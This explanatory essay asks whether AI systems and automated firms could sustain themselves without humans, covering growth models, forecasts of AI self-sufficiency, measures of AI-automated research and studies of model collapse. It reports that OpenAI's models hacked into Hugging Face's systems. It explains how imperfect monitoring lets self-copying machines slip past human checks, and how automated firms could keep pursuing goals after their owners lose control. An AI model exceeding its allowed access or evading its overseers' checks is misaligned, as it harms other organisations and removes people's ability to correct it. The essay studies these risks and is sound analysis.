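Scott Alexander's blog post *Ascended Economy?* describes such an economy. It begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the final customer is a mother driving her child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the executive with software and robots, and each change makes it more profitable. Later an automated investment fund buys the company, and its batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, there would be mines, factories and perhaps even spaceships, but none of it would be useful to anyone.

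He reduces the idea to two firms. One uses mining robots to produce steel, and the other uses steel to build mining robots. Each sells only to the other and accepts the other's product as payment. In principle, they could keep trading until the universe was full of steel and robots.

Whether this pair would grow or die out is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that making one unit of steel uses up 0.2 robots, because the robots wear out, and that making one robot uses up 3 units of steel. Each firm takes one period to turn what it has bought into what it sells. One unit of steel then becomes a third of a robot, and a period later that third of a robot has produced 1.67 units of steel. The growth factor for a single period is the square root of this:

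$$g = \frac{1}{\sqrt{0.2 \times 3}} \approx 1.29$$

So the economy grows by 29 per cent per period without selling anything to a consumer. If each robot took 6 units of steel instead, the factor would be $1/\sqrt{0.2 \times 6}$, or about 0.91, and the economy would shrink by 9 per cent per period. It breaks even at 5 units. With the two firms starting in balance, their output develops like this:

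| Period | Steel, at 3 units per robot | Robots | Steel, at 6 units per robot | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25.8 | 100 | 18.3 |
| 1 | 129 | 33.3 | 91 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 167 | 43.0 | 83 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 1,286 | 332 | 40 | 7.3 |

Both firms can also make money. If a robot takes 3 units of steel to make and sells for 3.87 units, the robot firm earns a return of 29 per cent. The steel firm earns the same return, because it wears out robots worth 0.775 units for each unit of steel it makes.

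### Von Neumann's expanding economy

Alexander's two firms are a tiny example of a model that the mathematician John von Neumann presented at a Princeton seminar in 1932. In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, von Neumann wrote that goods are produced above all from each other, and that production may be circular, with two goods each helping to make the other.

His economy has any number of goods and any number of processes for making them. Running process $j$ at level $x_j$ uses up $a_{ij}x_j$ of good $i$ and yields $b_{ij}x_j$ of it one period later. The economy can grow by a factor $g$ if, for every good,

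$$\sum_j b_{ij}\,x_j \;\ge\; g \sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j$$

which means that this period's output of each good has to cover the next period's larger need for it. For the two firms, this gives one condition for steel and one for robots:

$$x_{\text{steel}} \ge 3g\,x_{\text{robot}} \qquad x_{\text{robot}} \ge 0.2g\,x_{\text{steel}}$$

Together they require that $0.6g^2$ be no more than 1, so the highest possible $g$ is again 1.29.

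*Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* (Peskin, 2019) describes von Neumann's model as distinctive because it does not separate producers from consumers. People appear in it only as workers. *The von Neumann Model and the Early Models of General Equilibrium* (Zalai, 2004) explains that von Neumann counted the consumption of workers' households as an input to production, limited it to the necessities of life, and assumed that all other income went into expanding the economy. The equations therefore treat a worker's bread the same way as a furnace's coal. If a robot could do the work for less than the price of the bread, the fastest-growing economy would have no workers.

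Consumption beyond the necessities slows this economy down. HET Website's *Von Neumann System* adds owners who spend a share $c$ of their profits on themselves, and finds that

$$\text{growth rate} = (1 - c) \times \text{interest rate}$$

In the steel and robot economy, the interest rate is 29 per cent per period. The economy would grow by 29 per cent per period if owners reinvested all their profits, by 14.5 per cent if they consumed half, and not at all if they consumed all of them.

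An automated economy would not necessarily collapse without consumer spending. A fall in consumer spending hurts firms today because most sell to people or to other firms that do. But it would not hurt a steel firm whose customers were robot firms, as long as the robot firms kept ordering.

Von Neumann assumed that natural resources could expand without limit, and Zalai stresses that he never offered the model as a description of a real economy. The figures for steel and robots also leave out the two firms' other inputs. Real firms would need electricity, chips and machine tools, and might need some work that only people could do, a possibility the economist Pascual Restrepo examines in his growth model. Most importantly for the argument about wants, von Neumann assumed that income gets reinvested, which requires somebody or something to place the next order.

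### How a loop could start

Alexander himself is not sure that such a loop would ever form. He reasons that the first companies had to sell to people because there were no other buyers. The next ones could sell to companies that sold to people, and so on. Every company would therefore serve human demand, however indirectly, and there is no human demand for two firms that only supply each other. Similarly, a fund may belong to another fund, but the chain of ownership should end with a person.

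Alexander can think of three exceptions. First, a loop might form by accident, as when two pricing programs reacted to each other and drove the price of a book about fly genetics above 20 million dollars. Second, errors could build up along a supply chain. If a hundred layers of firms lay between a mine and its final customers, and each layer served the next slightly wrongly, the mine might end up doing something no customer wanted. Third, people could deliberately set up organisations with aims of their own, such as an automated charity that funds mathematics research forever. He doesn't think such a charity would change much, because its influence would be limited to its share of the money.

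That limit holds only while the charity's share of the economy stays small. Suppose it owned 0.1 per cent of the economy and reinvested all its profits, growing by 29 per cent per period, while human owners consumed half of theirs and grew by 14.5 per cent. The charity's wealth would overtake everyone else's after about 58 periods. It would eventually have to give money to mathematicians, which would slow its growth, but an organisation instructed only to grow could keep reinvesting all its profits.

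Even without any accidents, human demand might come to play only a very small role. Alexander notes that an economy can grow much faster than the number of people, and he imagines the very rich ordering glacier water from Pluto because they can't think of anything better to buy. Such an economy would still nominally exist to serve people.

### When machines copy themselves too often

Accidents and drift would be fairly harmless if markets corrected them. A firm that makes the wrong thing loses customers and usually either changes what it does or closes. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models when this correction would fail.

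In Ely and Szentes's model, machines use electricity to produce output, which they divide between new machines and goods for people. A machine's software is a single number, $h$, which is how many new machines it makes before it turns to consumer goods. Each machine lasts one period, so people do best when $h$ is 1 and each machine makes one successor, then uses the rest of its output for consumer goods. A machine copies its software onto every machine it makes. People own the firms and all the electricity, and they decide how much power each machine gets. Ely and Szentes remark that being able to unplug the machines appears to be a best-case scenario for humans.

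Suppose that a copying error creates a few machines with an $h$ of 1.01, so that 100 of them make 101 successors. If buyers can read the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for these machines. Running them to make extra copies then loses money, firms give them less electricity, and the error stops spreading. If buyers cannot tell the machines apart at all, the faulty ones get as much electricity as the others and their numbers double in about 70 generations. Machines with a higher $h$ spread faster. The only stable outcome is then one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

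In the realistic case, buyers get an imperfect reading of how many copies a machine has made. The reading can be wrong by up to $a$ in either direction, so a normal machine gives a reading between $1-a$ and $1+a$. A faulty machine gives itself away only when its reading is above $1+a$. Even if buyers destroyed all its copies whenever that happened, the faulty type would still spread as long as

$$h \times G(1 + a - h) > 1$$

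where $G(1+a-h)$ is the probability that its reading stays in the normal range.

For example, let the readings be wrong by up to 10 per cent, with larger errors steadily less likely than smaller ones:

| Copies per machine | Chance of an abnormal reading | Surviving copies per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |

The buyers can eliminate the machines that make 5 per cent too many copies, but not those that make 1 per cent too many. If they improved their instruments to be accurate within 1 per cent, they could also catch the machines making 1.01 copies, but those making 1.0001 would still get through. Ely and Szentes prove that some faulty type always gets through unless monitoring is perfect, and that zero human consumption is again the only stable outcome. In that outcome, people still own every firm and power station, but the price of electricity has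 fallen to zero.

The proof depends on the assumption that measuring errors close to the maximum are very rare, so a slightly faulty machine almost never gives an abnormal reading. If every error up to 10 per cent were equally likely, the 1.01 machines would give abnormal readings 5 per cent of the time, and buyers who destroyed the copies could limit their numbers. The model also assumes that nobody can repair the software. A real manufacturer could compare each copy with the original, bit by bit, but this would not help if each generation of AI trained the next instead of copying itself.

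The firms in the model also respond only to prices. In a real economy, people would notice that there was less and less to buy, and a government could order the machines switched off, which would be easier while people still controlled the electricity supply.

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich doubt that selection would work against people. In *The Selfish Machine*, they argue that intelligent buyers do the selecting in a market, and that these buyers may well prefer docile, obedient machines. Dogs are a good example of what such choices can produce. Boudry and Friederich accept, however, that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they were "going feral" and reproducing without human supervision. Ely and Szentes would presumably reply that the buyers in their model already try to breed docile machines and fail because they cannot see small faults. The comparison with dogs looks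 more convincing if buyers can see such faults or repair them afterwards.

### Orders that outlast their owners

The machines in Ely and Szentes's model do not want anything. Their software determines how they divide output, and the kinds that make more copies become more common. Similarly, the Autofac scenario allows for tools that, much like Dick's factories, go on producing what people built them to produce after nobody is left to consume it.

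Alexander goes further and suggests that a company run by software might pursue the goal of maximising shareholder value without keeping its shareholders alive. If automated investors could take their place, the company might carry on without them. People would have given the company its goal, but it could keep pursuing that goal after they were gone, as a thermostat keeps heating a house after the owner has died.

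The two sides disagree about what happens when people stop giving instructions. Those who think human demand is indispensable are imagining a tool that acts on request, such as a chatbot, which would have nothing to do in the empty data centre in Virginia after its last request. Their opponents are imagining systems that would start new tasks themselves, either because they had acquired lasting goals or because they were still carrying out instructions from owners who no longer mattered.

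The 70 per cent estimate in the Autofac scenario covers only the lasting goals. It is a prediction that developers will not soon give AI a source of motivation, and it may be right. But a steel firm could keep buying robots without motivation, as long as it had software that could run the business, an instruction to reinvest the profits, and legal control of a bank account. The owners could lose their influence over the firm while they were still alive and the instruction remained in force, because people can lose control of institutions little by little, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment. Human demand would remain necessary only if people had to renew the firm's instructions periodically and the firm actually stopped when they didn't.

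## The case that AI systems could sustain themselves

The steel firm and the robot firm could manage without consumers, but they would still need electricity, chips and repairs. AI could do without people altogether only if machines could provide all of these.

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines its title term as a population of AI systems, together with their chips, robots, factories and power supply, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely with no humans alive. Such a population would pass Cotra's removal test for the whole planet.

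### What the machines would have to do

AI systems would have to start with repairs. At a data centre in Virginia, for example, robots would need to restart the chillers, replace worn-out pumps and keep the building weatherproof, while other robots responded to alarms at the power plant that supplies it.

The AI systems would also have to multiply. At first they could fit more copies on the same chips by making their software more efficient or by training smaller models to do the work of larger ones. If each improvement halved the computing power a copy needed, ten improvements would allow about a thousand times as many copies. But Cotra expects these savings to run out eventually.

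After that they would need more hardware. Robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power stations. Even an AI population that never grew would eventually need to do most of this, because chips wear out.

Growth would then use up the power and raw materials that were easiest to get. A population that doubled every year would be about a thousand times larger after ten years, so it would have to keep finding new sources. It would also have to cope with heat and pollution from its factories and protect itself against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

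All of this would eventually require new science. Cotra thinks the hardware might end up unrecognisable, perhaps as microscopic machines that are made of common elements such as carbon and oxygen and could copy themselves within hours, like bacteria. She told Lee that such machines might arrive before robots could run today's factories, in which case self-sufficient AI would not need a conventional robot workforce.

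### Why the robots have to be in place

Cotra's test depends on the robots and power plants that AI systems already run, so they cannot pass it on ability alone. She allows that a capable AI with too few robots might find a creative way to survive, but it would have little time to improvise before the power went out.

This makes the forecast depend on business decisions as well as technical progress. Cotra regards that as an advantage because she expects the decisions to follow quickly. Once AI can handle every step of its own production, she thinks AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers will race to automate, since automated production would be faster and cheaper. If a supplier was slow, an AI company could start making the part itself. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Anyone who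 expects a much longer delay has a real disagreement with her about the future, and she wants a definition that reveals such disagreements.

Vaguer definitions can hide them. Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, about a panel in New York where the moderator defined AGI as "AIs that can do everything humans can do" and asked whether it was more likely than not by 2030. About seven of the ten panellists said yes, but eight of the ten expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she pressed some of them, they switched to a much weaker idea of AGI.

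In January 2026 Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. On this forecast, if a plague killed all humans early in 2036, the AI systems would probably keep running for centuries. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, mainly because he thinks robots and factories will take much longer to develop.

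### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

AI systems will probably become self-sufficient gradually. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI systems do most of the research, robots do much of the physical work, and nobody is sure whether the few humans still involved could be replaced. In a later post, she therefore defines three thresholds along the path, which apply to any kind of work.

Let $H$ be the share of output that would be lost if all the humans left, and $M$ the share that would be lost if all the machines disappeared. The thresholds are then

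$$\text{adequacy: } H < 100\% \qquad \text{parity: } M > H \qquad \text{supremacy: } H < 0$$

Farming has not reached even the first of these. Tractors and combine harvesters are so productive that yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent without them, but if nobody could do any farm work, the machines would stand idle and the whole harvest would be lost. The two losses add up to far more than 100 per cent because people and machines depend on each other. In the table below, only the first row describes real farms:

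| Farm | Lost without humans ($H$) | Lost without machines ($M$) | Threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 100% | Over 90% | None |
| Robots can barely cope alone | 98% | 95% | Adequacy |
| Robots do most things well | 60% | 97% | Parity |
| People get in the way | −2% | 100% | Supremacy |

More simply, the definition implies that parity is the point at which machines alone would produce more than humans alone. On the third farm, robots alone would bring in 40 per cent of the harvest and people alone would bring in 3 per cent. People would still be well worth having there, because without them the farm would lose 60 per cent of its harvest.

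Cotra uses chess as an example of supremacy. Computers playing alone now win more games than teams of a human and a computer for the same amount of money. A human with a computer partner can draw against another computer, but only by accepting every move the partner chooses.

People are necessary to an activity until AI reaches adequacy in it, and they remain useful until AI reaches supremacy. None of these thresholds determines whether people would be valued.

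### Six milestones and their dates

Cotra applies the thresholds to two kinds of work that she thinks will set the pace for all the others. The first is AI research, which means working out how to make better AI systems. The second is AI production, which covers everything needed to build and run them, including chip factories, the companies that equip those factories, and power plants.

| Threshold | AI research | AI production |
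|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI systems alone make some progress, however slow | Machines alone can make and power some new AI hardware |
| Parity | AI systems alone would make more progress than researchers alone | Machines alone would produce more than people alone |
| Supremacy | Research goes faster without human researchers | Production rises when people leave |

She expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, and would not have been totally shocked if it already had. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) gives her median date for research parity as early 2030, meaning that she thinks it equally likely to come before or after then. She thinks research supremacy would follow within another year. Her median for production parity is mid-2032. Adequacy has to come before parity, so her median for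 production adequacy can be no later than mid-2032, and production supremacy would come last.

Adequacy in production is slightly weaker than self-sufficiency. Machines that could make a few chips by themselves would meet the threshold for adequacy, but if the chips wore out faster than the machines replaced them, the machine population would shrink, much as the steel economy did when each robot took six units of steel.

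Cotra thinks that by the time AI production reached supremacy, people would be worse than useless for any physical goal whose success an alien judge could check, such as mining ore or launching a rocket. Drawing a café for a customer who has not finished imagining it would not count, because an alien could not tell when the drawing was right.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave somewhat later medians of early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for production parity. The second date is for a harder milestone that also covers everything needed to win wars.

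The gaps between these dates are a misleading guide to how long each stage would take, because any stage might take a very long time, and these possible delays add up and push the later medians back. In Redwood Research's own example, its median for research parity is about three and a half years before its median for AI that beats the best human experts at every kind of remote research work. But if parity arrived before 2035, it would expect the second milestone to follow in only about 1.75 years. Similarly, Cotra may expect production parity to follow research parity by less than the two and a half years between her medians.

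### Why research would come first

AI research happens mostly on computers, so AI systems can take part in it without hands. Cotra argues that they could soon do it alone, based partly on METR's measurements of models' *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that it can complete about half the time. METR estimated a horizon of around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, though the true figure could have been anywhere from about 5 to 66 hours. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR could say only that the horizon of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was "at least" 16 hours, because it was running out of tasks that were hard enough.

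Research projects take months or years, but people usually divide long projects into shorter pieces. Cotra suggests that AI systems that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might keep a project of any size moving. Some would manage and divide the work, others would do the pieces, and good notes would replace a human team's memory of the whole project. She thinks this probably wouldn't work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

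If research did reach parity, she expects the later milestones to follow quickly, because the equivalent of millions of researchers, rather than thousands, would be working to improve AI. Within about a year they would produce systems that learned new skills from far less data than today's systems need, including how to operate robots, mine ore and manufacture chips. Reaching the production milestones would then depend mainly on deploying AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. In the 80,000 Hours interview she suggested people might do much of the building. AI systems better than any human expert at computer-based work could direct human workers to make the robots, and might be able to produce everything they needed within a year or two.

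One uncertainty is whether research by AI systems would speed itself up. Improvements tend to get harder to find, and this could cancel out the benefit of having better researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome this. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, that the first doubling of their efficiency takes 12 months, and that each doubling lets them do twice as much research per month. The length of each later doubling then depends on how much harder it is than the one before:

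| Work needed, compared with the previous doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 3 times as much | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |

Progress accelerates in the top row but slows in the bottom row, even though the researchers there keep improving. The example assumes that research needs only researchers, but real experiments also need chips. A fixed stock of chips would slow progress in both rows, and a shortage of data might too.

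Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency doesn't require AI progress to accelerate, since an AI population that improved slowly, or hardly at all, could still maintain and copy itself. But her predicted dates do depend on acceleration, because without it AI systems would learn about mines and factories at roughly today's pace.

Physical skills could also take a long time to learn even if AI research went quickly. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the outside world limits the speed of AI development. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he and Cotra discuss self-driving cars, which have to fail on real roads before developers can learn from the failures. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. A system that needed fewer examples would learn sooner, but a mining robot would still need some time in real mines to fail and learn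 from it.

### How much AI research AI does now

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which published them in September 2026. The company calls its measure the R&D Automation Index, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as a way for the public to see how far AI is building the next version of itself. It uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research institute, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the results for August:

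| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research |
|---|---|---|
| AL3 or above | At AL3, large parts of a task under close human direction | Over 90% |
| AL4 | Most of a task from a brief instruction, while a person supervises | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
| AL5 | Finds the problem, decides what to do, then builds, tests and releases a solution | None in any area measured |

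Anthropic estimated these figures about itself from internal records such as Slack messages, and it calls the index a prototype. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledged that such measurements have no standard method and that using AI to evaluate work done by AI is risky.

Even if the figures are right, none of them measures whether research would continue without people. Suppose AI led 99 per cent of a company's research and only humans could do the remaining 1 per cent. If that 1 per cent was choosing which experiments to run, research would stop when the people left, so AI would not have reached adequacy. On the other hand, people may supervise work that AI systems could have finished alone, only more slowly or with more mistakes. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent is good evidence that AI has become more useful to researchers,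 but it doesn't show whether the researchers are still necessary.

Much of the supervision is automatic too. According to Mint, about 30,000 AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitoring program checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second program reviewed the records afterwards and passed about 50 of the most serious cases a week to people.

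People also still decide when the work happens. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI gave an update in early September on its pursuit of automated research, saying it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The pause shows that people could stop the research, but it doesn't show that the research couldn't continue without them.

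### How close AI research is to parity

Speed is a better guide to parity than the share of work, because it measures what people would lose without AI. If research goes $s$ times as fast with AI as without it, losing the AI would cost

$$M = 1 - \frac{1}{s}$$

of the current pace. In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Losing the AI would therefore cost less than half the current pace. For research to have reached parity, AI systems working alone would have to manage more than half of it. Cotra's guess, from earlier in the year, was that they would get badly stuck and that progress would stop within weeks.

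If she was right, Anthropic was far from parity. If the agents improved enough to manage a tenth of the current pace alone, parity would require people without AI to manage even less, so AI would have to be making research more than ten times as fast.

Fast coding alone cannot achieve this. Claude writes about 80 per cent of Anthropic's own code, by the company's account, but people then have to check it, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review has become the bottleneck. The company calls this an example of *Amdahl's law*. If a share $p$ of the work goes $k$ times as fast, the whole goes

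$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

times as fast. If coding were half of a researcher's job and went ten times as fast, the whole job would go only about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the speed. But a bottleneck is not always a necessity. If the reviewers vanished, the agents could use the code unchecked, and research would continue until the mistakes became too much for them.

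Outside assessments are harder to interpret. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied partly on a survey about how people used the company's models. METR (2026) concluded that the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the level of detail in its questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. This would happen after AI becomes useful but before it reaches adequacy, a period when the number of people who are strictly necessary may hardly change.

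METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had shared a good deal of private data with METR, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. METR employs Cotra, so its view is not entirely independent of hers.

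### The part that is hard to check

In early 2026, Redwood Research gave AI agents two very large software projects whose results were easy to check. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on them, after one or two hours of written guidance from a person. They could write their own tests and keep correcting the program until it passed, so a bad decision rarely ruined the result.

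The agents did much worse at improving a piece of AI research that people had already refined. They made about as much progress as a strong human professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. In AI safety research, they could often complete straightforward projects that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. The main obstacle was that they sometimes judged a result to be good when it wasn't.

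Redwood Research observed that this kind of judgement was improving much more slowly than the agents' general abilities. It also expected fast progress in 2026, so later models may already do better. The results suggest that people were most useful for choosing problems and recognising good answers. Research might have continued without them, since an agent with poor judgement and plenty of computing power might still occasionally find an improvement.

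Cotra makes a similar point about adequacy. Tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might advance AI research a little over several years, but nobody would know, because no company would hand its research over to agents that could barely do it. A company could test this directly by sending its researchers home for a few months and seeing how far the agents got, but it has little reason to try while it is racing competitors and its researchers still speed up the work.

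## Whether AI can keep learning without new human data

If an AI company permanently replaced its researchers with AI agents, the agents would eventually have to train new models. They would still have everything people had written up to that point, but nearly all new text would come from AI systems. Progress would depend on how much models can learn from other models' output, and on what else they can learn from.

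### Model collapse

The results of an early experiment were discouraging. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write 64 more tokens after each block. This produced an artificial data set as large as the original, which they used to train a second model. The second model wrote the training data for a third, and so on through nine generations.

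Each generation was scored by its *perplexity* on real articles. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Training on the real articles lowered the first model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations, trained only on generated text, did worse by 20 to 28 points. In a second version, each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original articles, and performance declined only slightly.

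One prompt in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* is a passage about who built medieval church towers. The first model continued to write about churches but muddled the dates. Each later generation was trained on the previous one's output. Generation 5 produced a list of languages, and generation 9 produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

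This decline is called *model collapse*. Rare material disappears first. In the late stage, the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

The main cause is sampling. Suppose that one sentence in 10,000 mentions a certain village, and that a model which has learned this perfectly writes 10,000 sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the village is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 37\%$$

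If that happens, the next model's training data won't mention the village, so that model cannot pass it on. Rare words disappear first, because common ones are almost never lost this way. Shumailov and colleagues also describe two smaller causes: a model may be too simple to represent its data, and training may not find the best fit. These errors can add things that were never in the original, and the jackrabbits may be an example.

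A bell curve shows the same process with less to keep track of. Suppose that someone draws 100 values from a bell curve, fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, draws 100 fresh values from the fit, and repeats. The fitted variance, which measures how spread out the values are, is

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

The formula measures each value's distance from the sample's own average $\bar{x}$. The sample always lies a little closer to its own average than to the true one, so the result comes out too small by a factor of $1 - 1/n$, on average. With 100 values, that is a loss of 1 per cent per round:

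| Rounds | Average variance left | Variance left in a typical run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% |
| 50 | 61% | 36% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% |
| 200 | 13% | 2% |

The median run loses more variance than the average suggests, because a few runs keep a high variance by chance and raise the average. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when estimating the variance would stop the average from falling, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the outcome of a single run is what matters, because a developer trains only one series of models.

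More data slows the loss of variance. The average variance halves in 69 rounds with 100 values, but takes about 6,900 rounds with 10,000.

### Keeping the original data

Severe model collapse depends on discarding the old data. The ninth model in the experiment could have learned about jackrabbits from an encyclopedia, just as the first could have, if it had been trained on one. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers keep the old data.

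Researchers trained series of small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, which was used to train the next model. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on real data rose with every round. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, the error stayed level or fell. This held for models of four sizes, from 9 million to 125 million parameters.

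A simple mathematical model explains the difference. If each round fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, the errors after $n$ rounds are

$$E_{\text{replace}} = C\,n \qquad\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;<\; \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,C \approx 1.64\,C$$

where $C$ is the error of the first model, the one that learned from real data. When data accumulate, the batch that arrives in round $i$ is only $1/i$ of the total. Its random mistakes move the fit $1/i$ as far, which adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a case in between, where developers discard the old data but generate a larger synthetic set each time:

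| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace it with ever more synthetic data | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

The figures are multiples of $C$. More synthetic data slows the decline a great deal, but only keeping the original data stops it.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories in TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment were also synthetic. Having a fixed dataset to return to protected the models, whether or not humans had written it. For image models trained on photographs of faces, keeping the data slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

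In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. One team can call a result collapse because the error rose at all, while another can say the same result isn't collapse because the error levelled off. Schaeffer and colleagues judged that catastrophic decline is unlikely if developers keep adding to their data. They also calculated that in the simplest model, where each generation counts how often things occur and samples from those counts, the number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the amount of data times its variety. With roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing. But they expect some rare material to disappear much sooner, and say nobody knows how much.

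*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that a training set with as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as the set grows. This is compatible with bounded error. Suppose that error on purely real data is 1 divided by the amount of data, and that contamination adds a constant 0.01. Going from 100 units of data to 10,000 would cut the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 with real data, but only from 0.02 to 0.0101 with contaminated data. Adding more contaminated data would keep lowering the error slightly, but never below 0.01.

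A company without people could probably prevent its models from collapsing by keeping its archive of human text. This would preserve their existing abilities, but to improve, the models would need something that corrected their errors or supplied information missing from the archive.

### How alike the models are

Models might be able to correct one another's mistakes. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues for variety among them. But variety can help only if the models differ, and there is a good deal of evidence that they make the same mistakes.

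*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

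More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but voting did not always select it.

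Forecasting shows what the loss of independence costs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, it says, the figure is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. If $N$ forecasters make errors of the same size with a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, averaging their forecasts leaves a share

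$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}$$

of the error variance. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 would still have 85 per cent of it, and a thousand such models would have 77 per cent. For people with a correlation of 0.2, the shares are 47 and 20 per cent.

Researchers disagree more about creative work. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time, and most of them compared it to a river. They also scored how similar answers were in meaning, on a scale where answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models' answers to the same open-ended question averaged between 0.71 and 0.82.

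Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same question will have a lot in common. Among pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent also scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original study's pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so sharing a question doesn't explain all of the similarity. They also found that time was an unusually favourable example, though a river still appeared in 80.5 per cent of their own 750 metaphors for time. Their main complaint is that nobody had asked people the same questions.

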